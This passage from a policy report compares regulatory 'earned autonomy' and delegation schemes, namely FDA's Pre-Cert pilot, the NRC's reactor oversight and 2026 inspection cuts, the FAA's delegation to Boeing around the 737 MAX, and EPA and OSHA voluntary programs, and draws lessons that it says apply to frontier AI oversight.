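Thompson and the senators agreed about the law but worried about different companies. The senators asked why FDA would precertify firms with little or no experience of medical devices. Thompson, whose clients are mostly established firms, worried about startups, which have less data to show an appraisal team. FDA had created Level 1 to keep the program open to newcomers. But a regulator has to trust untested companies unless it requires a track record, which shuts new companies out. FDA's answer to the senators did not resolve this problem, and Thompson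 dismissed it as "flowery language" about how open-minded the agency was.

### Why the pilot stalled

The FDA's final report largely confirms these warnings. The agency concluded that its approach was "not practical to implement" under current law and described several obstacles.

FDA limited the pilot to nine participants. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. FDA could have sought approval for a larger pilot, but it designed this one to stay below the threshold.

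The approval route was a more serious obstacle. FDA had chosen De Novo, a route for new types of low- to moderate-risk device that have no equivalent on the market. It explained the choice in a third January 2019 document, on the pilot's regulatory framework, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019). When FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device and can set "special controls", requirements specific to that class. FDA planned to write parts of the company appraisal into these controls, and an appraised company would already have met them.

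This was ingenious, but it had two drawbacks. First, few products qualify. In comments republished by Epstein Becker Green, Thompson estimated that unprecedented devices were 1% of the total, and with only nine participants, FDA could not test the idea on a broad range of them. Second, the special controls would apply to every later device of the same type, so competitors that had never joined the pilot would face requirements written around the appraisal. FDA had said that these companies could meet the controls in other ways, by submitting data with their applications, but they would still be subject to the rules.

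FDA also could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but each company kept its records differently, and FDA struggled to develop a consistent method for using them. Without one, it had no dependable replacement for the product information it proposed to give up.

FDA caused the last problem itself by starting the appraisals without fixed criteria, because it did not want to constrain the design too early. The results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. EPA had made a similar choice when it opened Performance Track before deciding what a top performer was. FDA's choice did less damage because FDA was still experimenting and had granted no relief, but it used up much of a small pilot. FDA concluded that future appraisals would need specially trained teams and criteria defined in advance.

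Thompson was harsher in an interview with Ferdous Al-Faruque for *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (2022), saying the agency had wasted years on a program it should have known it could not carry out. Thompson also blamed the industry for cheering it on.

### More than 250 ways to measure a software company

The pilot's main practical product was a catalog of more than 250 performance indicators and metrics that software companies use. FDA staff collected them from the appraisals, site visits, a public workshop, written comments, and published research. Many overlapped because companies had different names and formulas for similar things. FDA sorted them into nine groups: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something else), releases, rollbacks to an earlier version, services,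 and security.

Some of the formulas are simple. The complaint rate is the number of complaints in a period divided by the number of units sold. Defect density is the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. The success rate for fixing defects is:

(defects resolved − defects reopened) ÷ defects resolved

A company that resolved 200 defects and had to reopen 10 of them would score 95%.

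These measures help a company that wants to improve, but they are less reliable as an entry test. A company that tests its software thoroughly will find more defects than a careless one, so its defect density may look worse. Another of the FDA's example measures divides critical defects by all reported defects, and a company could improve that figure by logging more trivial ones. Complaint rates depend on users noticing a problem, and a patient whose app misses an early sign of disease may never connect the illness to the app. OSHA's injury rates also depended on reporting.

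Some indicators had little to do with safety. To illustrate how a company might learn from real-world data, the FDA's working model used the time taken to bring changes to market and the ratio of positive to negative reactions to new features. Both served the business goal of getting more people to adopt the software.

FDA had hoped to use the catalog to develop thresholds for excellence, but the published examples are formulas and types of data, without the scores a company would need to qualify for lighter review. FDA also reported in 2020 that measures of health benefit had been harder to find than measures of usability or of how quickly companies dealt with safety risks. This matters because the program relied on monitoring after release to make up for less review before it, and an app can run without crashing and please its users without improving their health.

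### What an appraisal could not replace

The FDA's central finding was that appraising a company could not replace reviewing a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It considered these reviews especially valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. Even among low-risk devices, the FDA needed more work to identify those for which the appraisal alone would be safe.

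Suppose a company reviews its code thoroughly, fixes defects quickly, and can trace every change to its software. It builds an app to detect irregular heartbeats and tests it mostly on people under 50. These practices don't show whether the app works for a 75-year-old, but a reviewer could learn that from the clinical data. Similarly, good general security habits help, but each product connects to different systems and gives attackers different openings.

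An excellent company would often have noticed the missing older patients, which is why appraising companies has some value. Suppose one in ten ordinary products has a serious clinical flaw, but only one in fifty from appraised companies does. Skipping review for 100 products from appraised companies would then let through about two flawed ones that a look at the clinical data might have caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the products do, so a regulator still has to consider the product before deciding to trust the company.

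FDA's wording allows that an appraisal could be enough for some moderate-risk (Class II) devices. Lenz read it more strongly, as a sign that Class II devices still need review before sale even when the company has passed an appraisal that goes beyond normal manufacturing rules. The evidence for the finding is thin because it comes from mock reviews of a few devices and the judgment of FDA's own staff. But FDA had promoted the idea for five years and had strong reason to report success, which makes its negative conclusion more credible.

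Despite this finding, the FDA thought that information about how a company develops software could count toward several of its products at once. A thorough appraisal of that process might reduce the number of individual reviews and let reviewers focus the rest on clinical performance, security and other matters they can judge only from the product itself. This is a much smaller concession than the "No Review" entries in the original table.

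### After the pilot

FDA still says on its web page about the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that a new approach would require a change in the law. The final report did not specify what that law should contain. Thompson told Al-Faruque of a fear that FDA wanted "unbridled power". But Steve Silverman, who once headed compliance for FDA's device center, argued in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserved a second attempt with more support from Congress.

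In December 2022, three months after the pilot closed, Congress instead endorsed a narrower solution by giving FDA explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans". A company submits a plan with its device that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. FDA had proposed a version of this for AI software in 2019, and Thompson had recommended it as something the agency could pursue without a new statute. It addresses the problem that prompted Pre-Cert, slow review of fast-changing software, without requiring FDA to decide which companies are excellent. Any company can submit a plan, and FDA examines each plan alongside the product it covers.

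FDA returned to selecting companies in December 2025, when it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. It began inviting companies to express interest in January 2026. Selected companies can ask FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect performance data and report it to the agency. TEMPO is tied to a Medicare payment experiment that rewards improvements in patients' health, so it may produce the evidence of benefit that was hard to obtain under Pre-Cert.

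The legal basis also differs from Pre-Cert's. FDA is using its discretion not to enforce a rule against particular companies, which avoids creating a new class of device that would bind their competitors. The participants take on a different risk, because the agency can later decide to enforce the rule. For patients, the important difference is that some of these devices may reach them without the ordinary review.

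## Reactor inspection and Boeing's delegated certification

Nuclear power and airliner manufacturing resemble frontier AI more than the industries covered so far do, because in each a few companies run a technology that can do great harm in a single accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 95 reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners.

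The NRC rates every nuclear plant and inspects the worse ones more. Reactor owners do not apply for lighter treatment. The FAA has Boeing employees do part of the government's certification work. Neither agency runs an earned autonomy program in the strict sense.

### How the NRC rates a reactor

The NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper, says the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque. The current process covers seven "cornerstones" of safety, such as preventing events that challenge the safety systems, keeping radioactive material contained and preparing for emergencies.

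The evidence comes from performance indicators that plant owners report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and from problems that inspectors find and write up. Each indicator and finding gets a color, from green (best) through white and yellow to red.

For findings about reactor safety, the color depends on how much the problem raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything above that is red.

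The NRC can rate a broken emergency pump by how much it raised the risk of an accident, even if none happened. This partly solves the problem of judging the risk of a disaster before one occurs, which OSHA's injury rates leave unsolved. But the rating is only as good as the risk model behind it, and the NRC can rate only the faults that someone has found.

The colors place each reactor in one of five columns of an "action matrix", which sets the agency's response. *Reactor Performance* (2024), from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, describes who responds at each level. Nuclear Engineering International reported the ratings for 2025.

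| Column | NRC's name for it | Response | Reactors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Baseline inspection only | 90 |
| 2 | Regulatory response | More scrutiny from the regional office | 5 |
| 3 | Degraded performance | More scrutiny from the regional office | 0 |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Attention from headquarters | 0 |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Attention from headquarters | 0 |

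Reactors in the first column still get extensive inspection. At least two resident inspectors work at every plant, and before the recent cuts the baseline program took 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. By comparison, OSHA's reviews of a Star site average roughly 20 to 50 hours a year, if return visits take as long as first ones.

The matrix works like Harrington's scheme, but with five groups instead of two. Reactor owners also have much less opportunity to cheat than Harrington's trusted firms, because inspectors are on site every week. Top-rated plants avoid only the extra inspections, so the NRC gives up little information by trusting them.

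### Palo Verde's downgrade and recovery

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows how a reactor moves through the columns. In 2004 the NRC learned that pipes meant to carry emergency cooling water contained air, which could have disabled the pumps after an accident. The agency issued a yellow finding, and all three reactors dropped to the third column. It kept the finding open because it was not satisfied that the owner had dealt with the underlying causes. After an emergency diesel generator failed at Unit 3 in 2006, an additional white finding moved that reactor to the fourth column. A large inspection team examined the whole site in 2007, and the plant returned to the first column in 2009.

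The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, called this the process at its best, although all three reactors spent more than four years outside the top column. In Harrington's model, slow recovery helps because a longer demotion gives firms more reason to avoid being demoted. But it also means a plant operates for years with known weaknesses, and the group complained that too many reactors were "loitering" in the lower columns. These points are compatible, because the regulator should get repairs done quickly and still wait before restoring trust.

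### What the indicators missed at Davis-Besse

The worst failure came early. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a hole in it about the size of a football. Coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years, and its boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized coolant.

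The plant's performance indicators were green at the time. One of them tracks coolant leakage, but the leak was far too small to change its color. Another counts sudden shutdowns, and the reactor had had none. Anyone who judged the plant by these indicators would have thought it was one of the better ones.

Boric acid had also built up on the reactor lid, and rust-colored deposits kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors. NRC inspectors knew about some of this but did not grasp what it meant. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. Having inspectors on site did not prevent the failure either, but they could have caught it because they could see the deposits, while the quarterly figures could not have revealed the hole.

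In fairness to the new process, most of the corrosion probably happened under the old one. The NRC later gave the plant a red finding, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The color scale was therefore a good measure of the danger once people had seen the hole, but it was no use in looking for it. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists still judges the new process better than the old one because it examines more areas, more often.

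### The 2026 cut in inspections

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest reduction in baseline inspection since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Combined with changes made in 2025 and other changes to security inspections, it cuts baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Hours at the typical site would fall from 2,012 to about 1,250. The two resident inspectors stay, and much of the reduction falls on visiting teams from the regional offices.

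The NRC staff argued that reactors have become safer while inspection has barely changed. Hours had fallen only 7% since 2000. Over the same period:

- Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60%.
- Sudden shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before.

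This is better evidence than EPA or OSHA had for their programs. Sudden shutdowns are hard to hide or dispute, and the staff relied less on green findings because those depend heavily on the inspectors. Regions had differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, and the count fell after the agency retrained its inspectors in 2015. It was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors away. If a regulator cut inspections because findings had fallen, its reasoning could therefore be circular, since fewer inspections can also lower the count.

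The evidence still does not show that 1,250 hours are enough. Reactors improved while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year on each site, and nobody knows how much the inspections contributed. The staff attribute the improvement to better equipment and maintenance, but concede that they cannot calculate the hours needed from these trends. They were also working under a 2024 law that required the agency to make inspection more efficient and a May 2025 executive order that directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

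The order of the work is another weakness. The NRC staff had planned to improve the performance indicators first and then drop inspections that the new indicators made redundant. After meetings with the industry, they decided that a wholesale revision of the indicators was not worth the effort and went straight to reducing inspections. So the NRC will inspect less while relying on largely the same indicators that stayed green at Davis-Besse.

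It is also ending the separate procedure for checking the figures that owners report, and moving parts of it into other inspections. The staff say those checks rarely found an error that changed a plant's column. This record is much better than that of OSHA's members, whose reported injury rates were often wrong, but reactor owners knew an inspector would check their figures.

The commissioners did keep a team inspection of how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems, which is the NRC's closest equivalent to auditing a management system. Obadina and Siwy describe the new version in the NRC staff slides *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. It will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four, and cover one area instead of four. Davis-Besse's owner had failed to find and fix its own problems, so this seems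 an odd inspection to cut back.

The cut also differs from earned autonomy in rewarding the whole industry. Every large reactor gets the smaller baseline because the average plant has improved. An owner that contributed nothing to that improvement benefits too, unless its own ratings bring extra inspections.

In security, the NRC is handing work to plant owners as well as making fewer visits. It has run mock terrorist attacks at each plant every three years to test the guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency will phase out the drills it leads by 2028, after which owners will lead them and the agency will observe. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress required the program after the September 11, 2001 attacks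 so that the tests would be independent. A company that plans the mock attack on its own plant has a reason to plan one its guards can beat. Aviation has much more experience with this kind of delegation.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has to approve an aircraft's design, its production and each finished airplane. The law allows the agency to delegate much of this work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years, for the same two reasons regulators give for earned autonomy.

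Under the current system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorizes a company, and a unit inside the company acts on the agency's behalf. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the members of Boeing's unit, called authorized representatives, were Boeing employees whose job was to decide whether the company's designs complied with federal rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, gives the fullest account of how this worked.

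Delegation was supposed to cover familiar, low-risk designs so that FAA engineers could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

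Boeing had not earned this growing trust. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, over problems that included tools left inside airplanes and subcontractors who falsified records. Some of Boeing's representatives had been arguing for the company when they were supposed to act for the government. Boeing settled the cases by paying $12 million and promising improvements, and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke those promises. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money. The FAA was delegating more work to Boeing even while investigating it, treating delegation mainly as a way to get the work done rather than as a reward for good conduct.

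### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

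Some of Boeing's authorized representatives had known about parts of the problem for years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
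- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The concerns did not reach the FAA.

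In several of these cases, no rule required the representatives to pass the information on to the FAA, and the committee thought this was part of the problem. If FAA engineers had been doing the work themselves, they would have heard the concerns directly. By delegating the work, the agency also lost what its engineers would have learned from doing it.

Pressure probably contributed too. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular omission. But it took place at the busiest stage of the MAX's certification, and the results stayed inside Boeing until a whistleblower gave them to the committee.

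The FAA also had failings. Its managers had sometimes overruled its engineers in Boeing's favor. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions in 2021, which matters because a report by one party's staff could be slanted. The OIG found that Boeing's unit was not set up to be adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is arguably more worrying than a breach would have been, because better enforcement of the existing rules might not have prevented the crashes.

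Keeping a task in government hands was not enough either, because the FAA still depended on Boeing for the facts. The FAA itself decided how much training pilots would need for the new aircraft. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign. Boeing later admitted to conspiring to defraud the FAA group that evaluated the training, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the resulting agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance program (Department of Justice, 2024). Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal, and the court dismissed the case in November 2025 after a new settlement.

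### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them, which closes the gap that had legally allowed Boeing's representatives to stay silent. The FAA approves the people who act on its behalf, and company managers may not interfere with them. Before the agency delegates work on critical design features, it must check the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots will react.

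An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit to make it harder for managers to retaliate against employees, but that opportunities for retaliation remained.

The FAA was more directly involved in certifying the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, which it approved on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' reactions, among other critical areas. It also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. That redesign caused part of the delay, so the delay is a poor guide to how much time closer review adds.

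### Taking back the final check and returning it

The FAA took back one task from Boeing, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished airplane needs before delivery, but never ended Boeing's delegation as a whole. Boeing lost this power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when the FAA was concerned about production quality.

The FAA returned this power to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these airplanes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" from the two sides, and it let Boeing certify every 737 MAX and 787 from July 20, 2026.

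This was a better test than EPA or OSHA ever ran. Both sides checked airplanes from the same factories over the same months, so a difference in their findings would probably have come from the checks rather than the airplanes. The FDA planned a similar comparison for software but did not get far with it.

The test has limits. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and what it stood to gain. The FAA's announcement contains no figures. Eight months is also a short time for finding rare defects. At 42 airplanes a month, Boeing and the FAA would each have certified about 170 MAX jets. If one jet in 170 had a particular serious defect, there would be about a 37% chance that none of Boeing's share had it, in which case the comparison would not test whether Boeing's inspectors would catch it.

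The final check may also matter less than it seems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in midair. The FAA had been issuing all the certificates for MAX jets since 2019, so its own inspection had passed that airplane. An inspector cannot easily see whether bolts are missing behind a panel on a finished jet. This supports the FAA's argument that returning the task to Boeing lets its inspectors spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. Inspecting individual airplanes would not have caught the MCAS fault either, because it was in the design.

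The FAA also separately limits how many MAX jets Boeing can build. After the panel blew out, it set the limit at 38 a month, then raised it to 42 in 2025. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency backed an increase to 47 and expected Boeing to ask for more. The limit costs Boeing sales, so it is a much stronger incentive than anything EPA could offer or withdraw.

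### Fewer checks or someone else's checks

Delegation is harder for outsiders to see than reduced inspection. Anyone can see that OSHA no longer makes routine visits to a Star site, but a certificate looks the same and has the same legal force whether a government engineer or a Boeing employee did the work behind it. The share of tasks delegated on the MAX could therefore rise from a third to nearly nine tenths without much public notice.

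Delegation also builds a conflict of interest into the reviewer's job. Boeing's representatives reviewed their own employer, and reporting a problem could delay an airplane their managers wanted to sell. OSHA's volunteer reviewers come from other member companies, which raises some concern, but they do not review their own employer.

Delegation is also harder to undo. OSHA can put a site back on its inspection list the same week, but an agency that has delegated most of its certification work for decades has fewer people who know how to do it and would need years to hire and train more. The FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates, a limited task at the end of the production line, and continued to delegate other work. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years.

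The NRC kept its own inspectors at every plant, an arrangement some proposals would copy inside AI companies. When Palo Verde's ratings fell, the agency could immediately send more. Its 2026 changes somewhat reduce its ability to do this, because they cut the regional teams while leaving the resident inspectors in place. If several plants got worse at once, the agency may not have enough inspectors to respond.

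## What separated the stronger designs from the weaker

The NRC's reactor program has the strongest design of the five cases, mainly because its inspectors stay at every plant, however good the plant's ratings. Performance Track and the FAA's delegation to Boeing have the weakest. This ranking covers only design, because the five cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature on safety.

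In the last column of the table, "measured" means someone counted a result that is relevant to the feature, and "inferred" means the support comes from how a case unfolded.

| Feature | Performance Track | VPP | Pre-Cert | Reactors | Boeing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority for the relief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Inferred, but strong |
| A measure that tracks the harm | No | Injuries only | No | Yes, for known faults | No | Inferred |
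| Verification before admission | Paper check | Site visit | Site visit | Constant inspection | Tighter since 2020 | Partly measured |
| Baseline oversight that no record removes | Little | Some | Ordinary review | Resident inspectors | Little on design | Measured elsewhere |
| Fast, automatic demotion | No | After deaths, since 2013 | Not tested | Mostly | No | Partly measured |
| Comparison with non-members | No | At entry only | No | All plants rated | One task | Measured elsewhere |
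| Evaluation planned from the start | No | No | Yes, but weak | Trends only | One task | Inferred |
| Freedom from membership targets | No | Not in the 2000s | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Inferred |

### Authority and the right measure

Legal authority has the clearest support, because FDA itself said Pre-Cert could go no further without it. EPA had similar trouble with Project XL, which ran from 1995 to the early 2000s and offered to waive almost any rule for a company that could show a better environmental result. It was far from clear that EPA could waive requirements set by Congress, and Coglianese and Nash report a common joke about the program, "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL". EPA had to write a separate regulation for each site. President Clinton had promised 50 agreements in the first year, but reaching the fiftieth took five years. Early proposals cost companies an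 average of about $350,000 each.

OSHA avoided this problem by limiting its relief to inspections, since an agency can usually decide whom to inspect. But legal authority alone doesn't improve safety. The law plainly allowed the FAA, for example, to delegate most of the work on the 737 MAX.

The NRC is the only one of these regulators that rates a fault by how much it raised the chance of a disaster. Davis-Besse is a reason not to rely too heavily on these ratings, because the NRC could not rate a hole that nobody had found. VPP's injury rates are a suitable measure of ordinary accidents but not of explosion risk. EPA already collected reports of toxic releases but did not use them to choose Performance Track's members. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2007) recommended adding releases and compliance to the program's criteria, and EPA agreed, although it disputed the underlying evaluation.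 It is still an inference that better measures reduce accidents, because nobody has compared accident rates under programs that used good and bad ones.

### Checks before and after admission

The evidence for verification is firmer, because visits to Performance Track and VPP members showed how often companies' own accounts were wrong. OSHA has since tightened its checks. According to GAO, OSHA reviewers must now compare a site's reported injury rates with the data they see on a visit, and the site must correct its records if the two disagree.

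Visits still have limits. VPP visits every applicant, yet some members' injury rates stayed above average for years. FDA found that even a good appraisal could not always replace looking at the product.

Baseline oversight gives inspectors a chance to notice a problem, but they also need to know what to look for. The best measurement of its effect comes from outside the five cases. Toffel and Short found that companies kept promises to police themselves mainly when regulators were watching. Pre-Cert put no patients at extra risk because FDA kept its ordinary review throughout. But resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of the leak without understanding them, and FAA inspectors passed the jet that later lost a panel.

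Automatic demotion measurably changes what the regulator does. More than half of VPP sites where a worker had died used to just stay in the program. After OSHA required its offices to suspend and review such sites, auditors found that the offices followed up every time. Nobody has measured whether this made the sites safer. Demotion also needs to carry a real penalty, since most trusted participants in the laboratory cheated even though demotion was automatic.

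### What a comparison can change

EPA's 33/50 program, which companies joined by letter, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Coglianese and Nash report that releases of the seventeen chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, beating EPA's goal of 50%, but that 28% of the reduction EPA credited to the program came before it began.

EPA then compared members with other companies and found that members cut their releases by 49% between 1991 and 1994, while the others cut theirs by 30%. The difference favors the program, but companies that were already planning cuts had the most reason to join. Khanna and Damon used statistical controls and linked the program to a decline of about 28% in the chemical industry's releases. Gamper-Rabindran later left out two chemicals that an international treaty was phasing out anyway. For the other fifteen, the program did not reduce emissions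 in most industries, and releases from chemical plants rose.

Researchers could make these comparisons because federal law requires companies to report toxic releases whether or not they join a voluntary program. Without such data, an agency has to persuade non-members to cooperate. Borck, Coglianese and Nash, in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*, warn that non-members may be less willing to answer a program's survey. They also warn of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. A regulator planning an evaluation would do best to choose a measure that every company already must report, and to record it before the first member joins.

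No sound comparison has shown that Performance Track, VPP or Pre-Cert improved safety. The closest evidence for any voluntary arrangement is Toffel and Short's matched study of EPA's Audit Policy, which did not promise fewer inspections. The FAA and Boeing alternated weeks performing one check, which was a real comparison, but it tested only who should perform that check, and the FAA published no figures. Pre-Cert's planned tests were weaker, but they still helped stop FDA from granting relief just because the idea was appealing.

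The evidence is better for requiring every company to have a management system. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) examines laws that require employers to have an injury and illness prevention program. Using data from 1982 to 2008 and controlling for the business cycle, long-term trends and changes in reporting, it finds that these laws reduced construction injury rates by 32% in areas where few workers belonged to unions. The effect was smaller where unions were strong, which the study attributes to existing joint training by unions and managers that served much the same purpose. These results support management systems as a way to prevent injuries, but they don't support inspecting companies less once they have one.

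### Growth and the participation paradox

Both EPA and OSHA treated a growing membership as a sign of success. EPA's managers aimed to raise the ratio of applicants to members by 25% each year, and OSHA advertised growth of 170% between 2001 and 2008 alongside its claims of "impressive results". Both programs recruited post offices. It is reasonable to infer that these targets did harm, since OSHA's regional offices were short of staff for reviews while headquarters was asking for more members. But growth cannot fully explain VPP's weaknesses, because the Labor Department's auditors reported many of the same problems in 2013, after the expansion had ended.

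Targets are tempting because programs with serious rewards tend to stay small. Coglianese and Nash looked for this pattern in 29 voluntary partnership programs that EPA ran in 2004. They rated each program's entry requirements and benefits on a three-point scale. A low entry requirement meant a short form and a general promise. A medium one added some evidence of action, and a high one also included screening or training. Most programs offered a standard package of public recognition and technical help, which counted as a medium benefit. High benefits usually included relief from regulation.

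| Entry requirements | Low benefits | Medium benefits | High benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No program offered high benefits for a low entry requirement, and average membership fell as the requirements rose. (The published cells add up to 28 programs, one short of the total.) SunWise, which sent sun safety materials to schools that filled out an online form, had about 13,000 members. At the other extreme, Sustainable Futures offered chemical companies faster regulatory treatment if they attended training and submitted several risk assessments, and three companies had qualified after nearly three years.

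The same pattern appears in EPA's best-known programs. About 1,300 companies joined 33/50, which offered only a certificate. Performance Track had about 550 facilities, and Project XL, which offered the largest relief, had about 50 participants.

Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to agencies and companies valuing the same relief differently. An agency takes a political risk whenever it relaxes a rule for a company that might later cause an accident, so it protects itself with stricter screening. When EPA proposed larger benefits for Performance Track in 2005, environmental groups objected that the program's entry test was too weak to justify them, and EPA adopted only modest changes. But many companies thought the relief trivial. Some managers said that keeping hazardous waste on site longer, one of the program's main benefits, would increase their risk of a spill and a lawsuit.

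Their survey of facilities fits this account, since applicants and non-applicants differed more on the burdens of joining than on the value of relief. Non-applicants gave paperwork time an average importance rating of 3.4, compared with 3.0 among applicants.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. Only four programs in the table offered high benefits. SunWise adds more than 2,000 members to the average of its six-program group, and Coglianese and Nash say they would probably have classed it as an educational program if EPA had not treated it as a partnership. They acknowledge that their ratings are imprecise and that they could not control for the number of eligible companies, the cost of the action each program required, the threat of regulation or how hard EPA recruited. The order of events is also uncertain, because an agency might set strict requirements first and then add rewards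 to compensate.

They found one closer comparison in two EPA awards for air quality in schools. The awards offered similar benefits to the same kind of organization, but one was easier to get. As predicted, the easier award had more members, 54 to 44. But if 98 school districts had each flipped a coin to choose an award, the split would be at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

VPP looks like a counterexample because it has had about four times as many members as Performance Track, even though its application takes about 200 hours and leads to a four-day visit. Coglianese and Nash reply that VPP had far longer to grow, and had only 71 sites at the age at which Performance Track closed. They accept that a large enough reward could in principle overcome the paradox and attract many companies despite strict screening, but they doubt that politics would allow it. Their data are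 a poor guide to a program that offered such a reward, or to one meant for only a few companies.

### The case for small programs

A small membership is a serious failing only if the program was meant to change an industry. Daniel Fiorino, Performance Track's former director, wanted the program to be selective because "the value of differentiation" would otherwise be lost. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski likewise argued that strict standards make membership a credible signal. Fiorino also gave a reason for such programs that does not depend on measured pollution. Borck and colleagues quote him as saying that a principal justification is "to build a foundation for increased trust" between regulators, companies and the public.

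Members seemed to value this. In EPA's 2004 survey, their most important reason for joining was a cooperative relationship with regulators, and in 2006 most said the program was worth at least what it cost them. The program's main critics, Coglianese and Nash, leave some room for voluntary programs, but write in The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* that these will at best be "only modest additions" to enforcement.

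The defense is reasonable, but trust is hard to measure. Borck and colleagues point out that complaints about a plant could fall because relations with its neighbors have improved, or rise because the neighbors have started talking to it. The members who praised the program were also companies that had chosen to join and stay.

A modest program also has to be cheap, but near its end Performance Track cost EPA $4.7 million a year. That was about $8,600 for each of its 547 members, several times what the regulatory relief saved them. Fiorino hoped such programs would be "a path for systemic change", but that would have required far more members than a selective program could admit.

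### Why one program closed and another survived

Performance Track and VPP had similar designs, so design alone is a weak explanation for why only one of them survived.

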